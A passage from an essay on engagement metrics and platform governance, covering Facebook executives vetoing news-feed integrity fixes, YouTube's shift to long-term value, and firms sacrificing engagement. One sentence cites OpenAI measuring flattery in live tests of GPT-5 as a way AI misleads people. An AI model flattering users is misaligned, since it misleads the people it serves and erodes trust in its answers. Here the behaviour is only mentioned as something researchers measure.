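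Reviewers achieve little if they can only advise, but at Facebook, several groups with the power to block a launch sometimes used it to stop fixes. The news team improved a score based on how informative users found articles, but Facebook blocked the launch, mainly over concern about its effect on publishers the model rated as low quality. Conservatives were accusing the company of bias at the time. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives also vetoed a plan to tell people when they had interacted with false news. The executives reportedly feared that the notices would go disproportionately to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed this and said the tool had been less effective than hoped.

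A veto therefore has to be limited to a narrow question. An editor who can reject a headline only when the article doesn't support it has less room to protect traffic or political allies than an executive who can reject anything for any reason. It also helps if the reviewer's bonus or budget doesn't depend on the metric. Written reasons for each decision would let others check how the reviewer used the veto, and a regulator could require the company to keep those records.

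### Long-term value as a target

YouTube now says it aims for long-term value to users, which it judges by whether they return and feel that the site delivered. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* quotes Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director, as saying that no single metric is a good indicator of value. He gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes, so YouTube evidently still regards this as a weakness of watch time.

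Using several signals makes it harder for a creator to succeed by exploiting one of them. It also makes the system harder for outsiders to check, because it has no fixed formula, according to YouTube. YouTube's statement describes an aim and doesn't show that viewers now see fewer misleading videos than when watch time mattered more.

The Twitter study of stated preferences doesn't fill this gap, because it found less anger, not more accuracy. OpenAI's measurements of flattery in live tests of GPT-5 are better evidence of honesty than any satisfaction score, because they measure a specific way of misleading people.

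### When companies gave up engagement

YouTube accepted 20% fewer views, and Google removed about half of its mobile search ads. Both companies had reason to think they were trading a poor measure of success for something more valuable. YouTube gained viewing time, which it said would create more opportunities for revenue, and Google's long-term studies indicated that fewer ads would be good for business. Upworthy accepted a possible loss of traffic but hoped that readers who stayed longer would attract advertisers.

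Facebook was less willing to accept a loss in a measure its executives still valued, and it weakened the "bad for the world" change when sessions fell. After the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers, which made mainstream outlets more visible and hyperpartisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", although nobody was sure how it would affect the time people spent on the site. Rosen said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

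These cases are a biased sample, because Google and YouTube chose which successes to describe, and much of what we know about Facebook comes from leaks and anonymous employees. Other companies may have made larger sacrifices or shelved better designs without the public finding out.

Lost user activity doesn't explain every delay, either. Facebook took three years to remove the angry face from its formula, though the removal had no measurable effect on activity. One of the proposals that failed in 2019 would have been an easy fix, according to the employee who described it, but Facebook's leaders first had to accept that different emotions could have different values. At the last minute, they decided not to apply the proposal worldwide.
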